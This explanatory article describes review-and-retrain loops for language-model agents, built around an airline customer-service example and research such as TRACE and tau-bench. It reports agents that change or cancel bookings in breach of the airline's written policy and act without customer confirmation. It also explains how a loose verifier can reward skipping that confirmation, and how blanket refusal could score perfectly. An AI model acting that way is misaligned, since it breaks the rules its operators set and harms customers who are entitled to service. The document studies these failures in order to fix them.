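# Scaffolding that reviews a language model and retrains it to close capability gaps

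## What a review-and-retrain loop is

A review-and-retrain loop is a process around a language model that examines the model's work, decides when to retrain it, and deploys the retrained model after testing. It is needed because ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine its output. A model that mishandles some kind of request will therefore keep mishandling it unless someone intervenes.

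An airline might use a customer-service agent, which is a language model together with the code, instructions and tools that let it act. This agent's tools look up and change reservations. A passenger with a basic economy ticket asks for a later flight. The agent has the text of the airline's policy, which forbids changes to basic economy tickets, but it moves the passenger to a later flight anyway. The next day it makes the same mistake with another passenger.

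*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in situations like this one. In one example, the agent should refuse to change a basic economy flight and offer to cancel and rebook instead. The booking software enforces some of the simulated airline's rules by returning an error when the agent breaks them. Other rules appear only in the policy text, and nothing stops an agent that ignores them. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in a model's failures on *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to *τ-bench*. The agent cancelled a basic economy flight that the passenger had booked 14 days earlier without insurance. The policy allows a cancellation if at least one of four conditions is met, but the agent cancelled the flight without checking any of them, and none was met.

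This is a capability gap, meaning something the model must do to succeed at a class of tasks but does not do reliably. The airline's agent may well check the fare rules in three conversations out of ten. This occasional success is one reason the fault is easy to miss and one reason training can fix it.

### Where an agent can change

The three places to intervene are the context, the scaffold and the weights. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) makes the same division. Chase wrote it for LangChain, which sells software for recording what agents do.

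The context is the text that the model receives with a given request, including any stored notes. The simplest remedy for the airline is a note telling the model to look up the fare class and its change rules before changing a booking. A written skill is a short stored instruction or program, like this note, that is added to the context when a task needs it. In *MetaClaw*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such skills from failed conversations. Writing a skill this way takes seconds, and the skill applies from the next task on. Deleting a line undoes it. The drawback is that every note takes up room in the context each time it is included.

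A note helps only if the model follows it, and the airline's agent already had the rule. Xia and colleagues give one example of a written skill fixing a failure and one of a skill falling short. An agent running on GPT-5.2 overwrote a file without saving a backup, and a one-line skill fixed that. An agent running on another model, Kimi-K2.5, received a skill for writing log entries but still left out a required field until training changed its weights. The contrast may be weak evidence that training was needed, because the models differ and the skill quoted for the log entry covers the time format but not the missing field, so a better note might have worked.

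The scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", is the code, instructions and tools around a model that turn it into an agent. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes the term as fuzzy but says it typically excludes code that alters the model's internals. The line between scaffold and context is also somewhat loose. Chase counts whatever all copies of the agent share as harness, and whatever configures the harness from outside as context.

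For the airline, a scaffold change could be a check inside the change-booking tool that looks up the fare class and refuses changes the fare doesn't allow. Adding the check takes a programmer's time or a run of a coding model. It takes effect with the next software update and can be removed by restoring the previous version. It is the best remedy for this one rule because it works whether or not the model follows the rule. Checks are less suitable when there are many rules that require judgement, such as whether the insurance covers a passenger's reason for cancelling. Nobody can write a check for every such rule, and an agent that acts before looking up the relevant information will fail again at the next rule without one.

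The remaining option is to change the weights, which is slow and comparatively expensive. Kang and colleagues used four to eight data-centre graphics processors and up to 40 rounds of training for each gap. Xia and colleagues put the training time at minutes to hours, but waiting for enough usable records extends the delay to days or longer. In return, the new behaviour takes up no room in the context and can carry over to rules that no note mentions. An operator can undo the change by restoring the old weights, but cannot remove only part of it. Retraining can also cause forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities when its weights change to add new ones. Chase describes this as an open research problem.

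### How training changes the weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small, chosen dataset. Supervised fine-tuning uses worked examples. For the airline, these would be conversations in which the agent looks up the fare, reads the rule and declines. Training makes the model more likely to produce each word of an example, given the words before it.

Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples. The model makes its own attempts, a program or model called a verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Yao and colleagues' verifier compares the booking database at the end of a conversation with the correct database, and checks that the customer received the necessary information. This check is fast and leaves little room for dispute, but it misses some failures. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still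 get full marks when it acts without the customer's explicit confirmation, although the airline policy in *τ²-Bench* requires a "yes" before any change to a booking. Training against such a verifier alone would not discourage an agent from skipping the question.

A widely used method of reinforcement learning for language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns credit according to how it compares with the others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as comparing multiple answers to a single question. If attempt *k* has score *r*, its credit (the "advantage") is

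$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Suppose the airline's model handles the same basic economy request eight times. Twice it checks the rule and refuses, scoring 1; six times it changes the booking, scoring 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each good attempt gets +1.73 and each bad one −0.58. Training then makes the words and tool calls of the good attempts more probable and those of the bad attempts less so, with a limit on how far a single update can go. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, gives every example the same positive weight.

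The older method, PPO, trains a second model of comparable size to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves much memory and computing. But if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. Kang and colleagues discard such groups. GRPO therefore strengthens behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. An agent that never checked a fare rule would first need worked examples or easier tasks.

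Training can leave the original weights unchanged and adjust only an adapter, a relatively small set of added weights. Adapters are usually of the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) type, which trains two thin tables of weights and adds their product to a much larger table of original weights. Each adapter in *TRACE* has about 1.6 billion weights, or 5.3% of the number in the underlying model. An operator can store the adapter separately, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

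### The airline's agent, once around the loop

The scaffold first saves every conversation as a trajectory, the full record of one attempt at a task: what the model saw, wrote and did, and the responses it received. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) gives its reviewing model these complete logs as well as the scores, so that it can diagnose particular failures. Each trajectory also needs a label for success or failure. A benchmark's answer key supplies this label, but an airline has no answer key and would have to rely on audits and complaints.

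The labelled trajectories go to the reviewer, a model or program that reads them and identifies why attempts failed. Kang and colleagues' reviewer compares failures with successes, since an omission that is equally common in both explains little. The reviewer should also check whether the agent was actually wrong, because *τ²-Bench*-style airline rules can be ambiguous. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) discusses a basic economy passenger who would accept an upgrade in order to change flights. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights and permits changes of cabin, but does not specify whether an upgraded ticket still counts as basic economy. Three models found the upgrade-then-change route but disagreed on whether the policy permits it. Under the answer key, it is permitted. Retraining on this case would teach the model one interpretation of an ambiguous rule that the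 airline ought to rewrite.

The review produces a named gap, a description, the trajectories that show it and a count of how often it occurs. A person or an automated system must then decide whether to respond with a note, a scaffold change or retraining. The trigger is the rule that starts a retraining run, such as a date, a count of failures or a halt in progress. In *MetaClaw*, training starts when enough trajectories have accumulated and the user is away, which the system infers from set sleeping hours, 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or a meeting in the calendar. Hebbar and colleagues leave the choice of response to a language model, which in all their experiments edited the scaffold first and switched to training the weights once gains stalled. The airline might similarly add the note and build the check into the tool first, then order training if unchecked cancellations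 and refunds continue.

The order to train includes the description of the gap and the failed trajectories. The next step uses these to build a training environment, a repeatable setting with tasks, tools and a verifier in which the model practises. In *TRACE*, a language model writes this environment as a program. The program generates passengers, reservations and requests, keeps the tools and rules of the real system, and works out the correct outcome of each task. The airline's version should include many passengers who are entitled to a change, because otherwise the model could get a perfect score by refusing everyone, and training would reinforce that behaviour.

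Training in the environment produces a candidate model, such as the old model plus an adapter. The candidate must then pass a set of tests, called the release gate, before it replaces the current model. The airline needs to know whether the candidate checks fare rules in conversations that were not used in training. It also needs to look for regressions, meaning anything the candidate does worse than the current model. In *TRACE*, combining adapters for four gaps raised the weaker of the two models from 24% (12 of 50) to 44% (22 of 50) on the airline tasks, a large gain that still left it failing more than half of them.

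The test cases must also stay out of training, which is easy to get wrong. In Hebbar and colleagues' experiment on classifying Chinese criminal charges, the training reward came from attempts run on the test cases. The final accuracy of 70.1% on those cases is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would classify new ones.

If the candidate passes, the operator puts it into service, keeps the old version available, and starts collecting trajectories from the new one. The old trajectories are then much less useful because they describe an agent that is no longer in service. *MetaClaw* applies a similar rule when it adds new notes, called skills, to its library. It discards the training records that predate them so that training does not penalize the model for failures a note has already fixed.

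None of these three systems completes the whole loop. *TRACE* has no trigger and ends with benchmark scores, *SIA* also stops at benchmarks, and the published *MetaClaw* algorithm deploys new weights immediately after training, without a release gate.

### What the loop is easily confused with

Many agents that fail a task read the error message and try again, so the customer may eventually get the right result. But retrying doesn't change the model, so the next customer faces the same gap. Retrying also does little for the airline, because the booking has already changed by the time anyone notices the error.

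Laboratories also release new models, and a new model may happen to check fare rules better. But a release serves many purposes, and its timing has nothing to do with this airline's failures. The review-and-retrain loop starts from the records of a particular deployment and targets the capability gaps found in them. The distinction is less clear when a laboratory trains a model for its own agent. Chase suggests one could view OpenAI's Codex models this way.

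Online learning, in the strict sense, updates the weights after every interaction. A review-and-retrain loop instead collects many interactions, reviews them, retrains the model and tests it before customers use it. It waits partly because, as Xia and colleagues point out, with too few trajectories the estimated direction of improvement is mostly noise and training becomes unstable. Updating after each conversation would also leave no time for a release gate. Continual learning is the broader term for gaining knowledge and skill over a sequence of experiences while keeping what was learned before. Critics of current models say they lack this ability on the job.

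### Forerunners

The loop combines older techniques. Operators of conventional machine-learning systems, such as spam filters and recommendation engines, have long retrained them automatically as new data came in. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a loop in which a language model wrote out its reasoning on many questions, kept the reasoning that ended in correct answers, trained on it and repeated the process. Expert Iteration, an earlier reinforcement learning technique, inspired the method. Questions that the model never solved gave it nothing to train on, so the researchers showed it the correct answers and had it reason towards them. The 6-billion-weight model scored 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model about 30 times its size.

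Unlike *STaR*, *Reflexion* (2023) left the weights unchanged. One model attempted a task, a second scored the attempt, and a third wrote a short reflection on it, which stayed in memory for the next trial. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), these trials continued until the scoring model accepted the result, so *Reflexion* was still largely a way of retrying one task. Together, the two systems had the main ingredients of a review-and-retrain loop, since *Reflexion* produced the written diagnosis that *STaR*'s retraining lacked. Hebbar and colleagues describe *SIA* as, to their knowledge, the only system in their comparison that updates both scaffold and weights. The comparison omits *MetaClaw*, which appeared two months earlier and updates both its written skills and its weights.

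## What memory and scaffold changes achieve with fixed weights

Retraining is slow and hard to partially undo, so the airline should first find out how much its agent can improve with its current weights. Improvement can come from the agent's memory, which is text or code that the scaffold keeps from one task to the next and puts back into the context, or from other changes to the scaffold. On some tests these changes raise scores by tens of points, and on others they do nothing or make the agent worse.

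### How an agent's memory works

An agent that uses memory must first decide what to write down. Anthropic's *Memory tool* keeps these notes outside the context and lets developers who build on the company's Claude models control where and how to store them. After wrongly moving a basic economy passenger, the airline's agent might save a note to look up the fare class first.

Agents that save more don't necessarily learn more. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) summarises experiments from Anthropic's 2026 research on agent memory and from Continual-ARC, a benchmark of whether agents improve through experience. In one experiment, an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept ten and got much further. The newer model saved plans and tested rules, and left out information it could already see. Saving selectively like this is probably good practice,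 but the newer model might have gone further with any set of notes, so the comparison doesn't show that the shorter memory caused the better result.

A hundred conversations may contain a single lesson about fares, so the next step is to condense them. ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* describes how Anthropic does this in a batch process it calls "dreaming". Dedicated agents read the transcripts of past sessions, look for patterns and propose changes to the memory. This resembles the review stage of a review-and-retrain loop, except that it leads to a better note instead of retraining.

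The agent then has to find the right note when it needs it. A small memory can go into the context whole, but with a larger one the scaffold has to choose which notes to include. Mem0, one of the memory systems tested in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), extracts memories at each step and fetches the ten most relevant ones for the next. A scaffold can also keep a short index in the context and let the model open the detailed files itself.

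Finally, the memory needs revising. If the airline relaxes its basic economy rules, the old note has to be removed. When several agents share a memory, they can overwrite each other's work. In a contract-analysis task that Lorica describes, agents that updated one shared table at the same time kept only 41 of 57 required facts. A version that gave each contract its own page and copied the terms word for word kept all 57.

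### What to store

The simplest thing to store is the raw trajectory. It keeps details that nobody recognised as important at the time, but it takes up the most room, and the model has to work out the lesson again each time it reads it.

A condensed lesson can apply to cases that look different. *ArcMemo* (2025) tests this on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles. A memory of one puzzle's full solution combines several ideas that rarely recur together, so the system stores each idea separately. Its score rose from 55.17 without memory to 59.33 with it. But condensing loses detail. If the airline's agent shortened its rule to "refuse basic economy requests", it would turn away passengers who are entitled to cancel.

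A written skill usually goes further than a lesson by setting out a procedure, but the model can still ignore it, which it can't do with a stored program. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs*, Liu, Ming and colleagues (2026) give each program two parts. The first checks the agent's situation and its next action, and determines whether to step in. The second replaces the action or adds a correction to the context. For instance, if the agent is about to give a final answer too early, a program can make it read a source first. The airline could use a program that detects when the agent is about to change a booking without looking up the fare, and looks up the fare instead.

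Liu and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions that require searching for information. The model averaged 20.5% with skills stored as text and 51.0% with skills stored as programs. The text version may have been a weak baseline, since the same model scored 31.2% in a multi-step search loop with no stored skills. Programs beat that loop by about 20 points, and by 25 when a second model helped choose between them. On mathematics, programs alone added less than two points over the loop, probably because a program can easily detect a repeated search or a premature answer, but not a flawed line of reasoning.

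### Comparing with an agent whose memory is wiped

Running an agent on the same tasks with and without its memory wiped between them shows how much the memory contributes, because whatever makes a task easy or hard for the model affects both runs. A high score alone doesn't show that memory works. As Lorica points out, an agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them.

Asawa and colleagues built their benchmark around this control. They express the difference as a share of the room for improvement:

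$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{r}_{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{wiped}}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_{\text{kept}}$ and $\bar{r}_{\text{wiped}}$ are the average scores with the memory kept and wiped, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible score. An agent that scores 0.40 with its memory wiped and 0.55 with it kept, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

The benchmark has six tasks, each a sequence of related problems with something to discover along the way. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names. Some product groups list prices in whole cents and others in dollars. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so an agent that remembers the layout should do better on later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent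 has learned becomes wrong.

These are the results for five ways of handling memory with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Memory system | What it keeps | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Extracted memories, ten retrieved at a time | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | The whole conversation | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Codex | A history that it shortens as it grows | 14.6% | $27.2 |
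| ACE | A playbook, updated after each problem | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | The model's own structured notes | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results for ACE and the notepad support this, but Mem0 matched the full history in both gain and cost. The largest gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, which still left about three quarters of the available improvement unrealized. That system improved most at forecasting sales and mapping radio channels, and little at poker, epidemiology or work on a codebase.

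Gain can also mislead when reported alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had a respectable gain of 18.2%, but its score with memory was only 3.5% of the way from GPT-5.4's score without memory to a perfect score. The same model with its full history got 22.3% of the way. Keeping a notepad may therefore have lowered the agent's starting level and memory may then have made up some of the loss.

The measured benefit of memory also depends on the choice of tasks. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences in which later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. The sequences with reuse separated good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the ordinary sequences, which did little to separate them. On ordinary and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made performance worse.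 An airline is a fairly favourable setting for memory because its customers ask for the same few things.

Gains were also uneven on two other benchmarks. *ContinualSkillBench* has agents work through 100 connected subtasks in each of five domains. Working in sequence generally helped, but how much varied substantially between models and domains. *PAST-Bench* compares agents with and without retained experience, across seven models and four agent frameworks. It also checks whether the agent saved, retrieved and updated the relevant information. Agents with equal gains can differ greatly on this, which matters to an operator because a gain that didn't come through the memory may not last when the tasks change.

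By contrast, Anthropic reported a 39% improvement on its own test of multi-step search when it combined the memory tool with automatic clearing of old material from the context. The figure covers both changes, so it doesn't show how much the memory tool contributed. Clearing old search results could help an agent within a single task even if it remembered nothing afterwards.

### How quickly notes fill the context

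Keeping the full history worked well for Asawa and colleagues partly because their sequences contained only tens of problems. A deployed agent carries on for much longer. Suppose a model can hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in its context and needs half of them for the current task. That leaves 500,000 for notes. If each task produces 1,000 tokens of notes and the agent completes ten tasks a day, the time until the space is full is

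$$\frac{500{,}000}{1{,}000 \times 10} = 50 \text{ days}$$

At the same rate, an airline agent that handles 1,000 conversations a day would fill the space in half a day.

Compressing each note to 100 tokens extends the 50 days to 500. Merging notes helps even more over time, since the hundredth passenger who wants to change a basic economy ticket probably teaches the agent nothing new. The memory then grows with the number of distinct lessons instead of the number of conversations, and the number of lessons should level off for one airline's policy.

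Retrieval removes most of the remaining limit. If the agent keeps only a 20-token index entry for each task and stores the details on disk, ten tasks a day use 200 tokens, and the space lasts 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. The difficulty is then finding the right note, and the way an operator organises the store can help. Lorica describes a test with questions about mergers, where the agent had to combine facts from several documents. It satisfied 73% of the marking criteria when it could only search the documents and 87% when it had a structured wiki. But such a wiki takes computing power to maintain and can grow larger than the documents it summarises.

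### How notes fail

An agent's memory can contain the right entry without that entry reaching the model. In one of the experiments Lorica describes, an agent framework stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but chose six memory entries before it read the next task. The right rule reached the model on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. The right fix for such a failure is to have the scaffold read the task before it chooses entries, rather than to retrain the model.

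Other notes reach the model but are out of date. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) deals with procedures that match the type of task but rest on an assumption that no longer holds. Searching for relevant notes won't filter these out, because the old note about basic economy tickets is still relevant after the airline changes its rules. Feedback isn't a reliable fix either. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept mistaken early beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Offline review may do better. Lorica describes an agent that kept going to the wrong place because of an incorrect note, until a review of its past activity caught the mistake.

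But review can introduce errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) examines what happens when a language model repeatedly condenses a memory, with snapshots after 1, 20, 50 and 100 rounds. The main finding is that useful memories become faulty as the model keeps updating them. An operator who keeps the original trajectories can at least rebuild a note from them.

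A correct, current note can still do harm if it belongs to a different kind of task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, studied an agent that repairs code and saves skills as it works. When all tasks shared one memory, skills from one family of tasks could hurt the agent's work on others. Retrieving skills only for the family they came from raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816, with the stored skills held fixed. In 27 further comparisons with the tasks in random order, the separated memory beat the shared one by 0.063 and beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. The shared memory was therefore no better than never updating, and perhaps slightly worse.

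### How much the scaffold can change

Besides storing notes, a scaffold determines what the model sees at each step and what it can do next. ARC-AGI-3 gives an idea of how much this can matter. The ARC Prize foundation designed this set of games to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out the goal.

In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. Both scores came out on the same day, so the 37-point difference doesn't reflect progress over time.

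The same model could play almost all of the games it failed in the Standard harness when it was given a different scaffold. A reviewer who read only the Standard failures might have concluded that the model couldn't play those games and ordered retraining. A capability gap depends on both the model and its scaffold, so it makes sense to try changing the scaffold before training.

The comparison is limited evidence about learning on the job. OpenAI's engineers designed the context features in advance, so the higher score doesn't show that the agent learned from its earlier failures. OpenAI may also have trained Astra to work well with those features, in which case another model would gain less from them. A score of 99.9% in a set of games also doesn't mean that better context management would get an airline's agent to check fare rules.

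Some systems have the model rewrite its own scaffold. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that does this in the middle of a game. The model saves memories, writes reusable skills, starts subagents (helpers that take on part of the work) and revises its own prompt. In earlier tests on two Pokémon games, it began with no memories, hand-made tools or game-specific scaffolding, and it reached early-to-middle milestones.

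The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) searches over versions of an agent's own code. Hyperagents (2026) also changes the procedure that produces the improvements (Yang, Wang and colleagues, *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, 2026). In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026), a model writes new memory systems as code, tests them and uses the results to guide its next designs. In four game-like settings, the designs it found consistently beat leading human-made ones.

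Improvements from repeated scaffold rewrites don't always add up. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026) tested programs that automatically improve agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Gains built on one another only when the improvement process checked for regressions, which discouraged shortcuts that worked on some tasks but failed on others. A rewritten scaffold therefore needs a regression check before release, just as retrained weights do.

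### When the model can't follow the advice

All these methods assume that the model can use what the scaffold gives it. Yang and colleagues tested this assumption with human-written skills, seven models and 607 tasks. Across all the tasks, the skills gave every model a small gain, with no clear difference between strong and weak models. They then selected 103 task-skill pairs on which stronger models benefited at least ten points more than weak ones. On these, the strongest models gained 29.2 points on average and the weak ones 1.2. Because the pairs were selected for having a gap, the size of the gap is weak evidence about skills in general.

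In 86% of the weak models' failed runs on these pairs, the model violated a requirement that the skill already contained, so more information would not have helped. Using 602 results, each for one model on one task, Yang and colleagues sorted the failures into four classes by how far the agent got. They also labelled the 103 pairs, some of which have more than one label because the weak models failed at different points.

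| Where the attempt broke down | Typical failure | Pairs | Suggested change to the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools | The model treats a file format as a tool, or stops at an error | 51 | Name the real tools and give a fallback |
| Keeping to the task | The model works on an example from the skill | 28 | Put the task and the place for the output first |
| Following instructions | The model completes part of a requirement | 35 | Give each requirement an action, a target and a completion condition |
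| Checking the result | The model submits a wrong value unchecked | 17 | End with a second calculation |

The second class includes tasks that a model completed without the skill but failed with it, because the skill distracted the model from the user's request.

Better-written skills recover part of the loss. When a stronger model, Kimi-K3, rewrote the skills with guidance based on the four classes, the average score of three weak models rose from 29.4% to 38.7%. When the weak models rewrote the skills themselves with the same guidance, the average fell to 27.1%. Detailed instructions about memory can also improve scores. Lorica reports that some older models needed explicit directions to read their notes, test assumptions and save verified findings. One older model's score rose from 0.364 to 0.641 after researchers gave it more detailed directions.

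Yang and colleagues also let each model revise its own skills over five rounds, this time using the record of its last attempt and the verifier's output. Without the guidance, Kimi-K2.5 rose from 61.2% to 76.5%, while the weakest model, Gemma-4-E4B, stayed below its starting score throughout. With the guidance, all seven models in this experiment finished 2.0 to 5.1 points higher than without it.

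Those differences are small for single runs. With the original skills, Gemma-4-E4B scored 2.9% in one run and 10.4% in another. That all seven differences point the same way is better evidence than the size of any one. The experiment also had each model retry the task it had just failed, so it measures improvement over repeated attempts and doesn't show that a revised skill helps with the next task.

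Some failures persisted through every revision. In one case the skill covered all four kinds of failure, and the model still did not rerun a script after correcting it. The airline's agent may have the same problem, since it already had the fare rule when it moved the passenger. The airline can still rewrite the rule as a specific action with a completion condition and make sure it reaches the model at the right moment. If the agent still changes bookings without a lookup after that, another note is unlikely to help, and a check in the booking tool or retraining is the better choice.

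## Finding out what the model lacks

Suppose the airline's agent moves another basic economy passenger, and an audit marks the conversation as a failure without identifying the cause. The agent may lack a skill, such as checking the fare before it acts. It may have lacked information because the scaffold never put the fare rule into the context. The lookup tool may have returned an error. The auditor may have relied on an ambiguous rule. Or the agent may handle most such requests correctly and have made a mistake this time.

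An operator should distinguish between these causes before retraining the model. Repairing a broken tool is faster than retraining the model to work around it, and training with a wrong answer key teaches the model wrong answers.

### Separating the causes of a failure

A single trajectory often fits several explanations of why an agent failed. *RESKILL* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that had to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine. It cooled an egg instead, and kept examining the mug without picking it up. The agent may have chosen the wrong object, left out the step of picking up the mug, or both. Rereading the trajectory won't show which explanation is right, but changing one thing and running the task again might.

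The simplest test is to run the task again with nothing changed. The attempts need some randomness, because a model that always writes its most probable next word will do much the same thing each time. If the agent succeeds in seven attempts out of eight, the original failure was probably bad luck. It may still reflect a capability gap, which by definition includes things the model does unreliably. Eight failures in a row don't prove that the agent can't do the task, since an agent that succeeds 30% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 6% of cases. Repetition measures only how often the agent fails, so finding the cause requires other tests.

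The reviewer can test whether a model lacks information by adding that information to the prompt. Kang and colleagues give an example from *ToolSandbox*, a test of tool use with tasks such as setting reminders. When asked in 2026 how many days remained until Christmas, the agent looked up the 2023 holiday and answered −823 days. If the agent gets the answer right once the prompt contains today's date, it can do the calculation and only lacked the date, which the scaffold could supply every time. Kang and colleagues treated the failure as a gap in reasoning about dates and trained an adapter for it, because the agent had a tool for converting timestamps and didn't use it. Both explanations fit the failure, but supplying the date takes so little work that an operator should try it first.

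Tools fail often enough to justify a separate test, which is to repair the tool or replace it with a working copy and run the task again. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool responses, of which 24,510, or about 14%, were errors. They sorted the errors into eight families by their wording. Unavailable servers, timeouts, rate limits and network failures, which practice at checking fares would not prevent, made up 53% of the matches. Invalid arguments, which are usually the model's own mistake, made up 10%.

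An error message in the trajectory can also come from a tool that is working correctly. In another of Kang and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to turn on the wifi. The call fails because the device is in low battery mode, and the agent reports the error and stops. The agent should have turned off low battery mode and tried again, which is a skill that training can teach.

The task itself can also be wrong. A reviewer can check this by testing whether the verifier accepts a known correct solution. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems on which an agent's fix must pass hidden tests. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding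 benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A reviewer who took persistent failure on these problems as proof of a capability gap could easily have been wrong more than half the time.

All these tests require the operator to run the task again. An airline can't do this with a real passenger, so it would need a copy of the booking system and a simulated customer. The alternative is to look for patterns across many records, which is how *TRACE* starts.

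### How *TRACE* identifies a gap

Kang and colleagues define a capability as one or more actions necessary for success on some subset of tasks. For example, finding the right customer's record is a capability because an agent can't cancel a flight or change a seat without it.

*TRACE* first has the agent attempt many tasks and divides the trajectories into successes and failures. A language model then reads the tool calls, the results and the final responses, and draws up a list of capabilities, each with a fixed name and description. Fixing the list in advance stops the reviewer from describing the same fault in different ways. The reviewer then goes through every trajectory again and gives it one of three labels for each capability:

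- **NA**: the task doesn't need the capability.
- **PRESENT**: the task needs the capability and the agent used it.
- **LACKING**: the task needs the capability and the agent didn't use it.

From these labels *TRACE* calculates an error rate for each capability, separately for successes (+) and failures (−):

$$\text{ER}^{\pm} = \frac{\text{trajectories labelled LACKING}}{\text{trajectories labelled PRESENT or LACKING}}$$

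Two further numbers decide whether the capability is worth training:

$$\text{gap} = \text{ER}^{-} - \text{ER}^{+} \qquad\qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{failures labelled LACKING}}{\text{all failures}}$$

*TRACE* selects a capability if the gap is at least 20 percentage points and the coverage is at least 10%. It repeats the labelling several times and keeps only the capabilities it selects consistently. One pass takes about five minutes, which is negligible compared with the training time.

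Suppose the airline has 100 labelled conversations, and the capability is checking the conditions before changing a booking.

| Outcome | Conversations | Need the check | Lack the check | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 40 | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Failure | 60 | 50 | 25 | 50% |

The gap is 40 points and the coverage is 25/60, or 42%, so *TRACE* would keep this capability. The two thresholds filter out different kinds of faults. If the agent forgets to greet the customer in half of the successful conversations and half of the failed ones, the gap is zero and the omission doesn't explain the failures. If a fault shows up in only two of the 60 failures, the gap may be large, but the coverage is 3%, which is too low to justify a training run.

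The 40-point gap is uncertain because the sample is small. A rough 95% interval runs from 22 to 58 points, and the low end is barely above the threshold. The coverage figure also doesn't mean that training would fix 25 failures, because the model can lack several capabilities in a single failed conversation.

### What the comparison can miss

Under Kang and colleagues' definition, an agent can't succeed at a task without a capability that the task requires, so the error rate on successes should be zero. The three successes in the example that lack the check must therefore be mislabelled. Perhaps the passengers were entitled to their changes, and the agent made them correctly without checking. In that case, the check wasn't necessary and the correct label was NA.

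The rate on successes is still useful as a rough estimate of how often the reviewer finds a fault that isn't there. Subtracting it from the rate on failures corrects for these false alarms if they are equally common in both groups. But a reviewer that knows a conversation ended badly may look harder for faults and raise more false alarms, which would inflate the difference between the two rates. An operator can reduce this risk by hiding the outcome while the reviewer assigns the labels.

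A more serious limitation is that the method can't identify a missing capability if the model never succeeds at tasks that need it. If every conversation about a partner airline's ticket fails, no successful conversation needs the relevant capability, so the error rate on successes is zero divided by zero and there is nothing to compare. Kang and colleagues want to filter out capabilities with uniformly low success rates because these often come from ambiguous tasks or bad annotations. The SWE-bench audit suggests that this is sensible, but the filter can also hide the airline's worst problem, so the operator would have to look separately at kinds of request that always fail.

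The gap is also only a correlation. Long requests fail more often than short ones, so anything an agent tends to leave out of long conversations will look like a cause of failure. The NA label reduces this distortion by excluding tasks that don't need the capability, but the remaining tasks can still differ in difficulty.

### From a gap to an adapter

On *τ²-Bench*, Kang and colleagues found four gaps worth training. The agent failed to check conditions before acting. It also misread structured records. In one conversation it mistook another cabin's price for the economy fare, calculated the wrong total and ran into repeated payment errors. The third gap was using the right tools with the wrong arguments, such as sending a refund to a gift card when the customer had paid by credit card. Finally, the agent often stopped before finishing the task. When a user asked it to cancel two reservations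 and change a third, it said goodbye after cancelling only one.

*TRACE* then has a language model use the failed trajectories to write a separate practice environment for each gap, where success depends mainly on the missing capability. It doesn't train on the benchmark's own tasks. Each random seed produces a different scenario. In the environment for structured records, when a task requires changing the database, an attempt scores 1 if it leaves the database in the correct state and tells the customer the right result, 0.3 if only the database is correct, and 0 otherwise.

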